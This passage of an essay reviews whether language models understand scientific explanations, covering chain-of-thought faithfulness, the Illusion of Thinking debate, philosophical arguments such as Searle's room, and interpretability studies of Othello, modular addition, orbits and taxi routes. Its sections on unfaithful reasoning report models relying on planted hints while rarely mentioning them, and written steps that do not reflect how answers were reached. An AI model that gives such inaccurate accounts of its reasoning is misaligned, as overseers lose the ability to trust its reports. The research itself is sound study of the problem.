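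These results are evidence against reading a chain of thought as a record of reasoning, but it is less clear that they support retrieval. The test mazes were new and random, so there was no stored path to retrieve, and the model with the wrong logs still solved five out of six. Its text had nothing to do with the maze it was solving, so it must have worked out the path in the network's hidden activity. But what it had learned was narrow. On cave-like mazes, which it had not trained on, it solved 11.7% of one type and 0.2% of another. A person who understood how to find a way through a maze would do much better on these.

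In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) replaced the words of a model's written reasoning with dots. They gave a small transformer a list of digit pairs and asked whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in both positions. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, since 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. On long lists, the model failed if it had to answer immediately, but it reached 100% accuracy if it could first produce a row of dots. On a related task, dots raised accuracy to 94%.

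The dots work because a transformer computes at every token, whatever the token is. At each dot the network can add up one pair of entries, and its next layer can check whether a third entry completes the sum. This only helps with problems that split into parts the network can work on in parallel. Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps does not split this way, because each swap acts on the result of the one before. Theorists believe that dots do not enable a transformer to track the cups through a series of any length, but that a written chain of thought does, because the model can read its own earlier results. Pfau and colleagues also had to specially train their model to use the dots, and commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, gained nothing from them.

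Larger models do gain from meaningless dots placed between a question and its answer, without any special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 short systems of equations in which each value depends on the one before. Adding dots raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%. The researchers could also recover the intermediate values from the network's hidden activity at the dots, in 82% to 94% of cases across four tasks and two models. On a task that asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the wrong answers tended to come from examples where the network had both numbers but not their sum. The model was using the dots to do arithmetic, which required computation beyond retrieving the atomic numbers.

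### Steps that make no difference

The maze and dot experiments show that a chain of thought can be irrelevant. They don't show how much of an ordinary one is. To measure this, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in one step of a model's working and recorded how much this changed the probability of its original answer. They did so once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered as well, because a step may look unnecessary only when the others make up for it. The step's score is the average size of the two changes:

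score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

If altering a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94 in the first test and from 0.30 to 0.25 in the second, the step's score is 0.03. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the share of decorative steps was nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps caused little loss of accuracy.

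However, deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined its accuracy. So the chain of thought does help cause the answer, but a minority of the steps account for most of the effect. Some of the others may be harmless repetition, as when a student checks a correct sum and gets the same result. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues also found cases where a check should have changed a model's answer and didn't. In one example, they altered the numbers before a correct self-check, and the model still gave the wrong answer.

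### What an unfaithful chain of thought shows

Other studies reach a similar conclusion by planting a hint in the question. Brauer and colleagues summarise research in which reasoning models relied on such hints but often mentioned them less than 20% of the time. A chain of thought is therefore a poor record of how the model reached its answer, but the model may still understand what the answer is about.

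People also give unreliable accounts of their own thinking. Suppose a physicist sees at once that a heavier bob will not change a pendulum's period, and when asked why, she writes down a derivation that played no part in her judgement. The derivation does not describe how she reached her answer, but it is still a good explanation of the pendulum, and we would still say she understands pendulums. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves cite classic psychological research on such after-the-fact accounts. They also limit their claim to whether users can interpret intermediate text, and leave open how that text helps the model.

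Unfaithfulness weakens some arguments that models understand. An examiner who accepts an explanation in place of hundreds of questions, as Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest, has to assume that the model used the method it described. One also can't infer that a model reasons well because its working reads well. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, drew roughly this inference about a model that had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. He told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI had released the chain of thought and anyone could see that the model reasoned as a human would. OpenAI had actually released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Although the proof is good evidence of the model's ability, the summary is much weaker evidence of how the model found it.

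Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which showing people a model's chain of thought, or a summary of it, made them more likely to accept the model's answer, even when the answer was wrong.

### The "Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a different case against reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). They wanted problems that models were unlikely to solve through training-data contamination and that could be made gradually harder, so they chose four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and ten need 1,023.

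*The Illusion of Thinking* compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, on 25 attempts per puzzle size. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on large ones. The reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they were well below their output limit. Giving the models the correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made almost no difference to where they failed, a result that Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) stress in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*.

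The most damaging reply concerns a different puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that with six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution. The Apple researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve it. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing of this reply.)

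Lawsen's other objection, that the models ran out of tokens, is weaker. At about ten tokens a move, the 64,000-token limit allows for 12 disks, but most models failed with fewer than nine. Lawsen suggests that they chose to stop early, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked, though there were few trials. This result is compatible with the retrieval view, because the program is a standard exercise in programming courses and would be easy to retrieve.

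Khan and colleagues offer a better explanation, which is that small errors add up. A model that gets each move right with probability p completes m moves with probability pᵐ. At 98.8% per move, it would solve five disks 69% of the time, eight disks 5% of the time and nine disks 0.2% of the time. On a graph this would look like a sudden collapse of reasoning, even though the model is equally reliable per move at every size. Most people would also slip somewhere in 511 moves, and we would not conclude that they had misunderstood the rules. Small errors don't explain why some models that managed more than 100 moves of the Tower of Hanoi failed at puzzles with much shorter solutions. Lawsen thinks those puzzles are harder because they offer more choices at each move. Another possible reason is that they are less common in the training text, and we cannot tell from the Apple study which is right.

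Khan and colleagues also gave a Python interpreter to o4-mini, which had labeled some solvable versions of the river puzzle impossible when it worked without one. Using the interpreter, the model simulated a plan for 20 pairs and a boat that holds four, found that the plan failed, and replaced it with one that worked. GPT-4o had the same tool but never detected that its plan was wrong. As in the earlier examples, the success is attributable to the model and its interpreter together.

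These results all concern models from 2024 and 2025. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the failure came from a quirk of training and that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". He works for the company that makes those models, and the article gives no test results for the claim, but it fits the general trend. It is also consistent with Kambhampati's reading of the Apple study. He thinks the study found the "inference horizon" of the models it tested, the furthest they could follow a procedure, and that training on more examples has since extended it.

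This flexibility is the main weakness of Kambhampati's hypothesis. In 2024, approximate retrieval implied that models could not plan. Now it has to account for a proof that nobody had written down, which he accepts as a real achievement. He describes the process as "stitching together" familiar steps into a plausible result, but mathematicians also build proofs from familiar steps. If retrieval covers that, the hypothesis rules out little that models might do and is mainly a claim about how they do it.

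### What text might leave out

The arguments about what text leaves out don't depend on these experiments. In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an influential version of the argument with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything above the water, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and begins replying in place of one islander. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which lies in the relation between words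 and something outside language.

The bear attack is the weak point of Bender and Koller's octopus story, because today's chatbots can give usable advice about bears. The octopus had read only two people's messages, whereas a language model has read much of what people have written about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller could reply that giving good advice does not amount to grasping meaning, but then they would need a reason other than the octopus's failure to conclude that it lacked meaning.

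They might still be right that the model's words are not about anything. The usual answer is that words can get their meaning from a community. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell the difference. A model's use of "elm" also descends from the usage of people who had seen elms. Anyone who thinks this is enough for Putnam but not for a model needs to give a reason. Even if it is enough for a model, it only shows that the model's words refer to things, and a child can refer to faulty wiring by saying "faulty wiring" without understanding the explanation.

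Direct contact seems less important for scientific explanation than the argument suggests. Physicists understand quarks without having touched one, and a physicist blind from birth can understand optics. They rely on theory, mathematics, and reports of other people's measurements. Many current systems also process images and can operate instruments or run simulations, so the argument applies fully only to models limited to text.

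Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, think that text leaves out much of what scientists learn by talking to one another. Harry Collins is a sociologist who spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists. A 2014 study recorded how those physicists decided to ignore a paper from the fringe of their field. They relied mostly on tacit knowledge built up through conversation in a small group, very little of which was written down. Early-stage science consists largely of such conversation, so a model that learns from the written literature will be least reliable there.

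This seems right about new and disputed findings, but it has little bearing on why pendulums slow down, which physicists settled in writing long ago. It also concerns access to specialists' conversations, which a physicist in another specialism has not heard either. A model could learn from recordings if the group agreed to make any.

In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of a famous probability puzzle, and about a year later models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne make the bolder claim that models improved because people had written about the puzzle in the meantime or corrected the models by hand, not because the models reasoned better. They then invented a new puzzle, on which models and people gave very different answers, and predicted that models would soon catch up for the same reason. This explanation may well be correct for these puzzles. But if failure shows that models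 do not reason and later success shows only that they have read more, no result could count against the claim. A fair test would use new puzzles that nobody had discussed before the model's training ended.

In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart (2025) argues that understanding a system in the practical sense requires having the skills to use it for one's goals and being responsible for having acquired those skills. Responsibility requires awareness of what one is doing and control over it. He argues that an algorithm has neither, because it is a set of rules and not an agent, and because its symbols have no connection to things in the world. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without being aware of what a protein is. He also thinks that scientific explanation usually requires practical understanding, so a system that lacks this understanding will often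 be unable to explain. He acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether machines can be responsible, and does not try to settle the dispute.

Even if all of this about responsibility is right, understanding may not require it. Suppose a student could take a pill that gave her every skill of an expert on springs. She would deserve no praise, but she could explain why the mass overshoots and what would happen on the Moon, and it would be odd to deny that she understood springs. Stuart himself allows a "deviant" kind of understanding that earns no praise, for tasks so easy that learning them takes no effort. It is hard to see why understanding a more difficult task should have to earn praise.

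### The room and the table

John Searle's Chinese Room argument, from 1980, is more radical because it applies to any computer program. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He knows no Chinese, but he uses the rules to choose which characters to send back based on the shapes of those he receives. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet he still does not understand a word. Searle argues that a computer likewise manipulates symbols according to their shape, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

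The standard reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including its rules and records, understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, and that he would then be the whole system but still not understand Chinese. But this assumes that Searle would know if the memorised system understood anything. Someone could follow instructions to calculate ½gt² without knowing that the result had anything to do with falling, and the procedure would still capture how the distance fallen depends on time.

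If the room can answer any what-if question about springs, its rules must represent in some form how stiffness and mass affect the period, because no practical list of answers would be long enough. On the internal-structure view, the important question is then what the rules contain. Searle thinks it makes no difference. He holds that brains understand because of their biological causal powers, which a program could only simulate. But he never said which powers these are, and a single neuron does not appear to understand Chinese any more than he does in the room.

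Searle's argument also supports Bender and Koller less than it seems to. When critics suggested putting the program in a robot with cameras, so that its symbols would be connected to the world, he replied that the cameras would only send more symbols into the room. If he is right, contact with the world would not give the program understanding. Searle also stipulates that the room passes every test, so no benchmark result could count for or against his conclusion about language models.

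Block's look-up table supports a narrower conclusion than Searle's objection, which applies to all programs. Block objected only to a particular way of producing answers, and he thought that a machine with the right kind of internal processing could be intelligent. If one shares the intuition that the table understands nothing, his example refutes the idea that understanding is just giving good answers. Applying the example to a language model would require showing that the model works like the table, but a full table would be far too large to fit inside one. A model can handle such a wide range of questions only through compression, and Block's argument leaves open whether that compression amounts to understanding.

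### Conscious experience

Some people think understanding must involve consciousness. The philosopher Galen Strawson describes a Frenchman and an Englishman who each speak only their own language and are listening to the news in French. They hear the same sounds, but the Frenchman has an experience of understanding that the Englishman lacks. On this view, a system that experienced nothing could produce a flawless explanation of why a mass on a spring overshoots without understanding it.

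Strawson's example makes it plausible that understanding often comes with an experience, but it doesn't show that understanding consists of that experience. Keil found that people can feel they understand helicopters and bicycles when they don't, and a physicist still understands springs while she is asleep. One could reply that the physicist would have the experience if she woke up and thought about springs, whereas a language model never would. Floridi and colleagues state that current models have no conscious mental states, but they don't argue for this, and there is no agreed test that would settle it. If understanding requires consciousness, then neither an exam nor an inspection of the weights can currently show whether a model meets that requirement.

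## The view that understanding depends on a model's internal structure

Dr Decode preferred EQUATION to LOOK-UP because she could see that one contained a formula and the other a list. On the internal-structure view, she used the right kind of evidence, and to decide whether a language model understands pendulums we have to find out what its weights compute. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this by forming a hypothesis about what some part of a trained network does, then altering that part and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

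### Features, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make a philosophical case that understanding depends on a model's internal structure. They start from the idea that to understand something is to see connections, and distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects.

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which one thing appears. The activity of a layer in a neural network is a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that corresponds to something in the input. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the bridge's name in several languages, to indirect descriptions and to photographs. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked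 the model about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The feature's responses show that it correlates with references to the bridge, and the experiment shows that it also affects what the model writes.

In state-of-the-world understanding, a model connects features to represent facts, such as the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist. Some of these facts stay fixed after training, while others, such as where the pieces are in a game, change as the model processes text.

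Principled understanding requires a circuit, a group of components that together carry out one computation. The circuit replaces memorised cases with a procedure that generates them, much as Kitcher thought a good explanation derives many facts from one pattern. A model could have a feature for pendulums and a stored association between pendulums and friction, and still be like the child who says "faulty wiring" without understanding how it causes a fire. To answer new what-if questions, the model would need a circuit that works out how energy loss affects the swing.

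### A game board inside a network

The best-known evidence that models track facts comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and any opposing discs trapped in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so it is hard to tell from a list of moves whose disc is on a given square.

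Beckmann and Queloz describe how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on such lists. The model almost always produced legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had withheld from training. A quarter of all possible games begin with that opening.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li's group used probes, which are simpler programs that learn to read a particular fact off a network's activity. Linear probes, which can only weight the activity values and add them up, did badly at telling whether each square was black, white or empty. More powerful probes got the error rate down to 1.7%, but a powerful probe might be working out the board from traces of the moves. Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to tell whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these were almost perfectly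 accurate. The network had stored the board in a simple form, though not the one Li's group first looked for.

Both groups also changed the stored board, for instance by flipping a disc, and the model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is strong evidence that the model was not just continuing familiar sequences of moves, but it comes from a closed game with 64 squares. Even in this game, Nanda's group found that the model relied less on the stored board near the end, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then.

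### Adding by rotation

The standard example of principled understanding is also from Nanda's group. They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 12, 9 + 5 makes 2, because 14 is two past 12. The group used the prime number 113 as the modulus, so 55 + 71 makes 13, because 126 is 13 past 113. They trained the model on only some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and did not give it the rule.

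The network soon got every training sum right and most others wrong, as a model that had memorised its examples would. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the other sums rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking". When Nanda's group examined the weights, they found that the network had learned to add by rotating points around a circle.

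On a 12-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 9 and 5, these give

cos(a + b) = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

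The angle with this cosine and sine is 60°, which is 2 on the clock. No step subtracts 12, because a full turn brings the point back to where it started.

To turn the angle into an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the sum. On the 12-hour clock, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, while its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.866. With 113 positions, the neighbours are only about 3° away and score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. The network widens the gap by doing the same calculation on five circles that turn at different speeds and adding up the scores. If the 12-hour clock had a second circle that turned 150° per hour, 2 would still score 1 on it, but its neighbours would score −0.866. Averaged over both circles, no wrong answer would score more than 0.5.

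The researchers also switched off parts of the network at various points in training to see how the change happened. The network first memorised the sums, then gradually built the rotation circuit alongside them. Training included a penalty on large weights, which eventually removed the memorised answers. Accuracy jumped only during this removal, after the circuit had formed. An examiner who tested the model shortly before the jump would have concluded that it had only memorised the sums, even though it already contained the general method.

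Beckmann and Queloz argue that this circuit meets philosophers' main conditions for explanatory understanding. It relies on true mathematical relations, brings thousands of facts under one principle, and extends to new cases. But a pocket calculator also contains a circuit that adds correctly, and few people would say that it understands addition. One could reply that the network learned its method and the calculator did not, but then understanding would depend on a system's history as well as its structure. The circuit also cannot answer a why-question about clocks, so someone might well accept everything about the rotations and still refuse to call them an explanation. The example does refute the claim that training a network to predict the next token can only produce a store of examples.

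### Tacit knowledge

A more modest claim is that structures like these give a model knowledge of a rule, whether or not it understands anything. Budding (2025) defends this claim in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, using the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge.

Davies's notion of tacit knowledge falls between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program that looks up the stored sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has explicit knowledge. A program that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally well to the rule that cats have pointed ears and the rule that cats have slit pupils, and its behaviour need not reveal which rule it follows, if either. On Davies's account, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if something inside it plays the rule's role in producing its behaviour without the rule being stated anywhere in the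 system.

He set three conditions. First, the system's inputs and outputs must mean something, which is easy to grant when they are sentences. Second, a single mechanism must handle all the cases that the rule covers, a condition he called causal systematicity. Suppose a system answers "Paris" both when someone asks where the Eiffel Tower is and when someone asks which city to visit to see it. The system meets this condition if one component produces both answers, so that changing the component changes both. It fails if it has a separate entry for each question, because one entry could then be changed without affecting the other answer. Third, the inputs that the rule covers must share some physical property that causes the system to handle them with the same mechanism.

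Davies thought neural networks would fail this last condition, because they represent the same word slightly differently in different contexts. The activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the activity in "a cup of coffee", so all the cases may have nothing in common. Budding replies that similarity is enough, since language models represent words with related meanings similarly and can therefore process them alike. This seems reasonable, but every language model meets this weaker condition, so the argument now depends almost entirely on causal systematicity.

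The evidence for that comes from Meng and colleagues, who edited the weights of an early language model, GPT-J, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change mostly carried over to rephrased questions and mostly did not affect unrelated facts. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. An especially serious reason for her caution is that Hase and colleagues found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the fact seemed to be stored. If so, a successful edit may override the original mechanism without showing where that mechanism is or whether there is only one.

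Knowing a tower's location is also very different from understanding why something happens. To apply Davies's test to a mass on a spring, researchers would have to find a component that a model uses to answer questions about stiffness, mass and the Moon, and show that altering it changes all these answers together, as a different law of motion would.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a law of this kind in a model of planetary motion. Kepler could predict orbits by describing them as ellipses, but Newton explained them by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

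F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

They then tested whether the model had anything like Newton's law to build on. A physicist who knows the law needs only a few measured forces to work out the rest, so they trained the model further on 1% of the forces acting on the planets of our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining 99% were poor. They repeated the exercise with the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted the model's predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

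F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't mention distance at all. When the researchers gave a much simpler method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

That comparison shows that one can recover the law from the right quantities, but the transformer had to extract those quantities from a long list of positions. A planet's mass also barely affects its orbit, so positions alone do not determine the force on it. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data, which left only the distance to vary. Their conclusion that the model relied on several narrow rules rather than a single law seems fair.

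Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun at the origin, with a number beside ten of them. It had to fill in the other numbers without being told that they were forces. In their printed example, the number is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01), and 2.909 × 10⁻⁵ when it is at (−26.04, −7.08). Multiplying each number by the squared distance from the sun gives 0.0212 both times, as an inverse-square law predicts. The missing number for the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), should therefore be about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

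Most of the models' answers were poor. Newton's law is in every physics textbook they trained on, so they most likely failed to recognise a case of it without the word "force". That is a gap in understanding, but the test covered only five systems, and a task that requires hundreds of numbers in one answer can go wrong for other reasons. The three models also date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

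*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the orbit model's failure to the way it received positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, each with its own token. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring bins as no more similar than distant ones, so it had to learn the layout of space from scratch. It learned this only roughly, and in its internal map a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. The network therefore lacked the accurate distance to the sun that it needed to compute 1/r².

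Liu and colleagues trained new models on exact coordinates, with some noise added to make them more robust. Predictions improved, but what the models learned depended on how much of the past they could see. With 100 earlier positions, probes could read the shape of the ellipse off the network almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions the results reversed, and R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The reason is that for a short time step Δt,

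next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

A model can fit an ellipse to 100 positions and continue the curve. When it is given just two, the only missing information here is the acceleration, which can be calculated from Newton's law.

The ellipse-fitting models also made better long-range predictions, since a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. In this case, rewarding accurate prediction would favour the structure that explains less. You can work out from the force law, but not from the shape of an orbit, how a planet would move if the Sun were twice as heavy. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based models would cope better with such unfamiliar cases. Their evidence comes from probes, so, unlike the altered boards for Othello, it does not show that the network uses the force to make its predictions.

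### The taxi model's map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reached a similar conclusion about transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. The most accurate model chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes was full of impossible streets and looked little like Manhattan. Forcing detours also made its routes much worse. The researchers concluded that the model had no coherent map of the city.

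Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined that model's internal activity and found a very accurate map. They could read the taxi's current intersection from this activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. A probe also recovered where a given turn leads in about 89% of cases. To test whether the model used this map, they changed its record of the taxi's location to another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then made the correct turn for the new location. It never did so without the edit, and edits towards random intersections worked only 8% of the time.

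The impossible streets came from the model losing track of the taxi's position. The model stores more than 4,500 intersections in a space with only a few hundred dimensions, so their directions overlap, and activity for one intersection partly activates others. This overlapping storage is called superposition. On ordinary rides, the signal for the true position is still the strongest. But the test rides typically started 32 moves from their destination, compared with 9 in training. Late in a long ride, the signal for the true position could become weaker than the signal for another intersection, and the model then made a turn that was legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's true position. A visitor with an accurate map can make the same mistake if she is wrong about which corner she is on. Strengthening the signal for the true position raised the share of rides without an illegal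 turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

This does not hold for every taxi model. In two others, trained on the shortest routes or on slightly varied versions of them, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read off fewer than a fifth of the intersections. The original verdict looks right for those models. It seems right for the orbit model too, since its internal map of space was poor. A bad route alone does not show whether a model lacks a map or has a good one but has lost track of its position.

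### Parallel mechanisms

A model that contains the right structure may still not rely on it alone. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the total is about 92, while others work out its final digits, and together they produce 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which many computations of widely varying quality run in parallel and contribute to the same output. The Othello model, for example, has special rules alongside its internal representation of the board, including one that applies only when a player takes square A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied.

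These mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of a syllogism, but the plausibility of the content can override its output. For example, if all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, then all apples are fruits. Models are more likely to accept this argument than an equally valid one concluding that some apples are institutions.

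This makes it risky to draw the same conclusions from a model's answers as from a person's. If a student correctly derives the period of a mass on a spring, we expect her to use the same derivation for another spring. A model may have reached the same answer through a sound circuit and several shortcuts that happened to agree, and on the next problem the shortcuts may outweigh the circuit. Beckmann and Queloz grant that people use shortcuts too, but think people can override them and also try to explain as much as possible with few principles. This is plausible, but they do not measure how large the difference is, and people also often reject valid syllogisms because they find the conclusions unbelievable.

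Researchers can partly separate the mechanisms a model uses to reason from those it uses to recite memorised text. Merullo and colleagues removed weights that matter for only a few inputs, which suppressed recitation but left most of the model's logical reasoning intact. The retrieval view and its critics are therefore both partly right, often about the same model.

### Structure that a model does not use

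Dr Benchmark could object that the right structure is irrelevant if the model doesn't use it. If he means structure that has no effect on the output, he is right, and defenders of the internal-structure view can agree. Davies's account already requires the structure to cause the behaviour, and Beckmann and Queloz treat causal influence as part of what makes something a representation. Because a probe can find information that the network never uses, the experiments in which researchers altered the Othello board and moved the taxi are especially important.

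The objection is harder to answer when a model uses the right structure only some of the time. The taxi model used its map on most rides and misapplied it on a few. I think it is natural to call this a failure of performance rather than competence, because the researchers improved its driving without telling it anything about the streets. They did tell it where it was, so some of the improvement came from their help. The orbit model is different, because even extra training on forces did not produce a sensible law.

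But if the taxi had lost its place on nine rides out of ten, it would be odd to say that it understood how to get around Manhattan just because it had a good map somewhere inside it. The transformer that learned modular addition went through a stage like this, when its rotation circuit had formed but memorised answers still made it get most new sums wrong. Defenders of the internal-structure view need to say how often the right structure must determine the model's answers, and that requires some standard of performance. Structure can explain why a model succeeds and help predict where it will fail, but the model's performance still needs to be tested.

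### What interpretability can establish

The clearest results so far come from small networks trained on narrow tasks. Researchers have also found millions of features in commercial models, and circuits for particular prompts, including one that produces medical diagnoses. However, in their July 2026 survey, *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann judge that current methods are still far from explaining everything language models do.

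Researchers can ask whether a model understands one specific thing, such as why a pendulum slows down, without a complete account. They would have to find where the model represents the pendulum's energy, lower the represented value, and see whether its answers about the swing change accordingly. A positive result would be fairly secure, but a negative one would be much weaker because the structure might be there in a form that nobody had thought to look for. The first linear probes missed a model's representation of the Othello board for this reason.

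Researchers also need to know what to look for. They could search the orbit models for a force because Newton had already described it. If a model contained the explanation of something scientists had not yet explained, nobody would know which probe to train.

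## How well models write, judge and teach scientific explanations

Looking inside a model takes a lot of work even for one narrow question, so most researchers who want to know how well a model explains things ask it for explanations and have them graded. The grader may be an expert, another model, or the person who wanted the explanation, and what we can conclude depends a good deal on which one it is.

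### Explanations for the public and for experts

In *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to explain 2,194 concepts in mental, physical and social well-being, once for the general public and once for experts, which produced 43,880 explanations. Two judge models (language models that grade the answers of others) scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on a rubric, a fixed list of criteria. Every explanation had to be accurate. Explanations for the public also had to be accessible and concise, give an example or analogy, and offer practical advice. Those for experts had to use the field's terminology, analyse the concept in depth, point out limitations and controversies, and cite research.

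The four larger models (GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) averaged about 4.2 for the public and 4.0 to 4.1 for experts. The best of the six small models scored 3.3 for the public and 2.8 for experts. All four larger models defined concepts well but were comparatively weak at practical advice and depth.

Accuracy also fell when the models wrote for experts, from 4.72 to 3.41 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 4.73 to 3.72 for o4-mini. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models make more things up for this audience. That may be right, but the judges measured accuracy against definitions from Wikipedia and dictionaries, and a good explanation for a specialist can differ from those without being wrong.

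In a further experiment, they trained a small model on highly graded kinds of explanation for 300 concepts and tested it on 300 others. The average score of its explanations for the public rose from 2.74 to 3.25. Training on the first set of concepts is unlikely to have taught the model much about the second, so it more likely learned the style of a good explanation. If so, the scores partly measure style.

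These results provide little evidence of how well models answer why-questions, because the prompt was "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and none of the criteria was whether the explanation gave a cause or a mechanism.

### Science questions and expert graders

School science includes many why-questions. Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write questions to fit American teaching standards and kept 2,228 of them for *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*. One asks how an invasive species causes native populations to decline. The reference answer is that it competes with them for food, space or light and often has no predators in its new home. A judge model gave answers to such questions no credit, half credit or full credit.

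Seven of the nine open-weight models scored 91% or more at their first attempt. The best, OSS-120B, scored 99% on both recall and conceptual questions. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest, dropped from 85% on recall to 77% on conceptual questions at middle-school level. So the weaker models are better at recalling facts than at explaining them, while the stronger ones do both equally well, at least on questions at this level.

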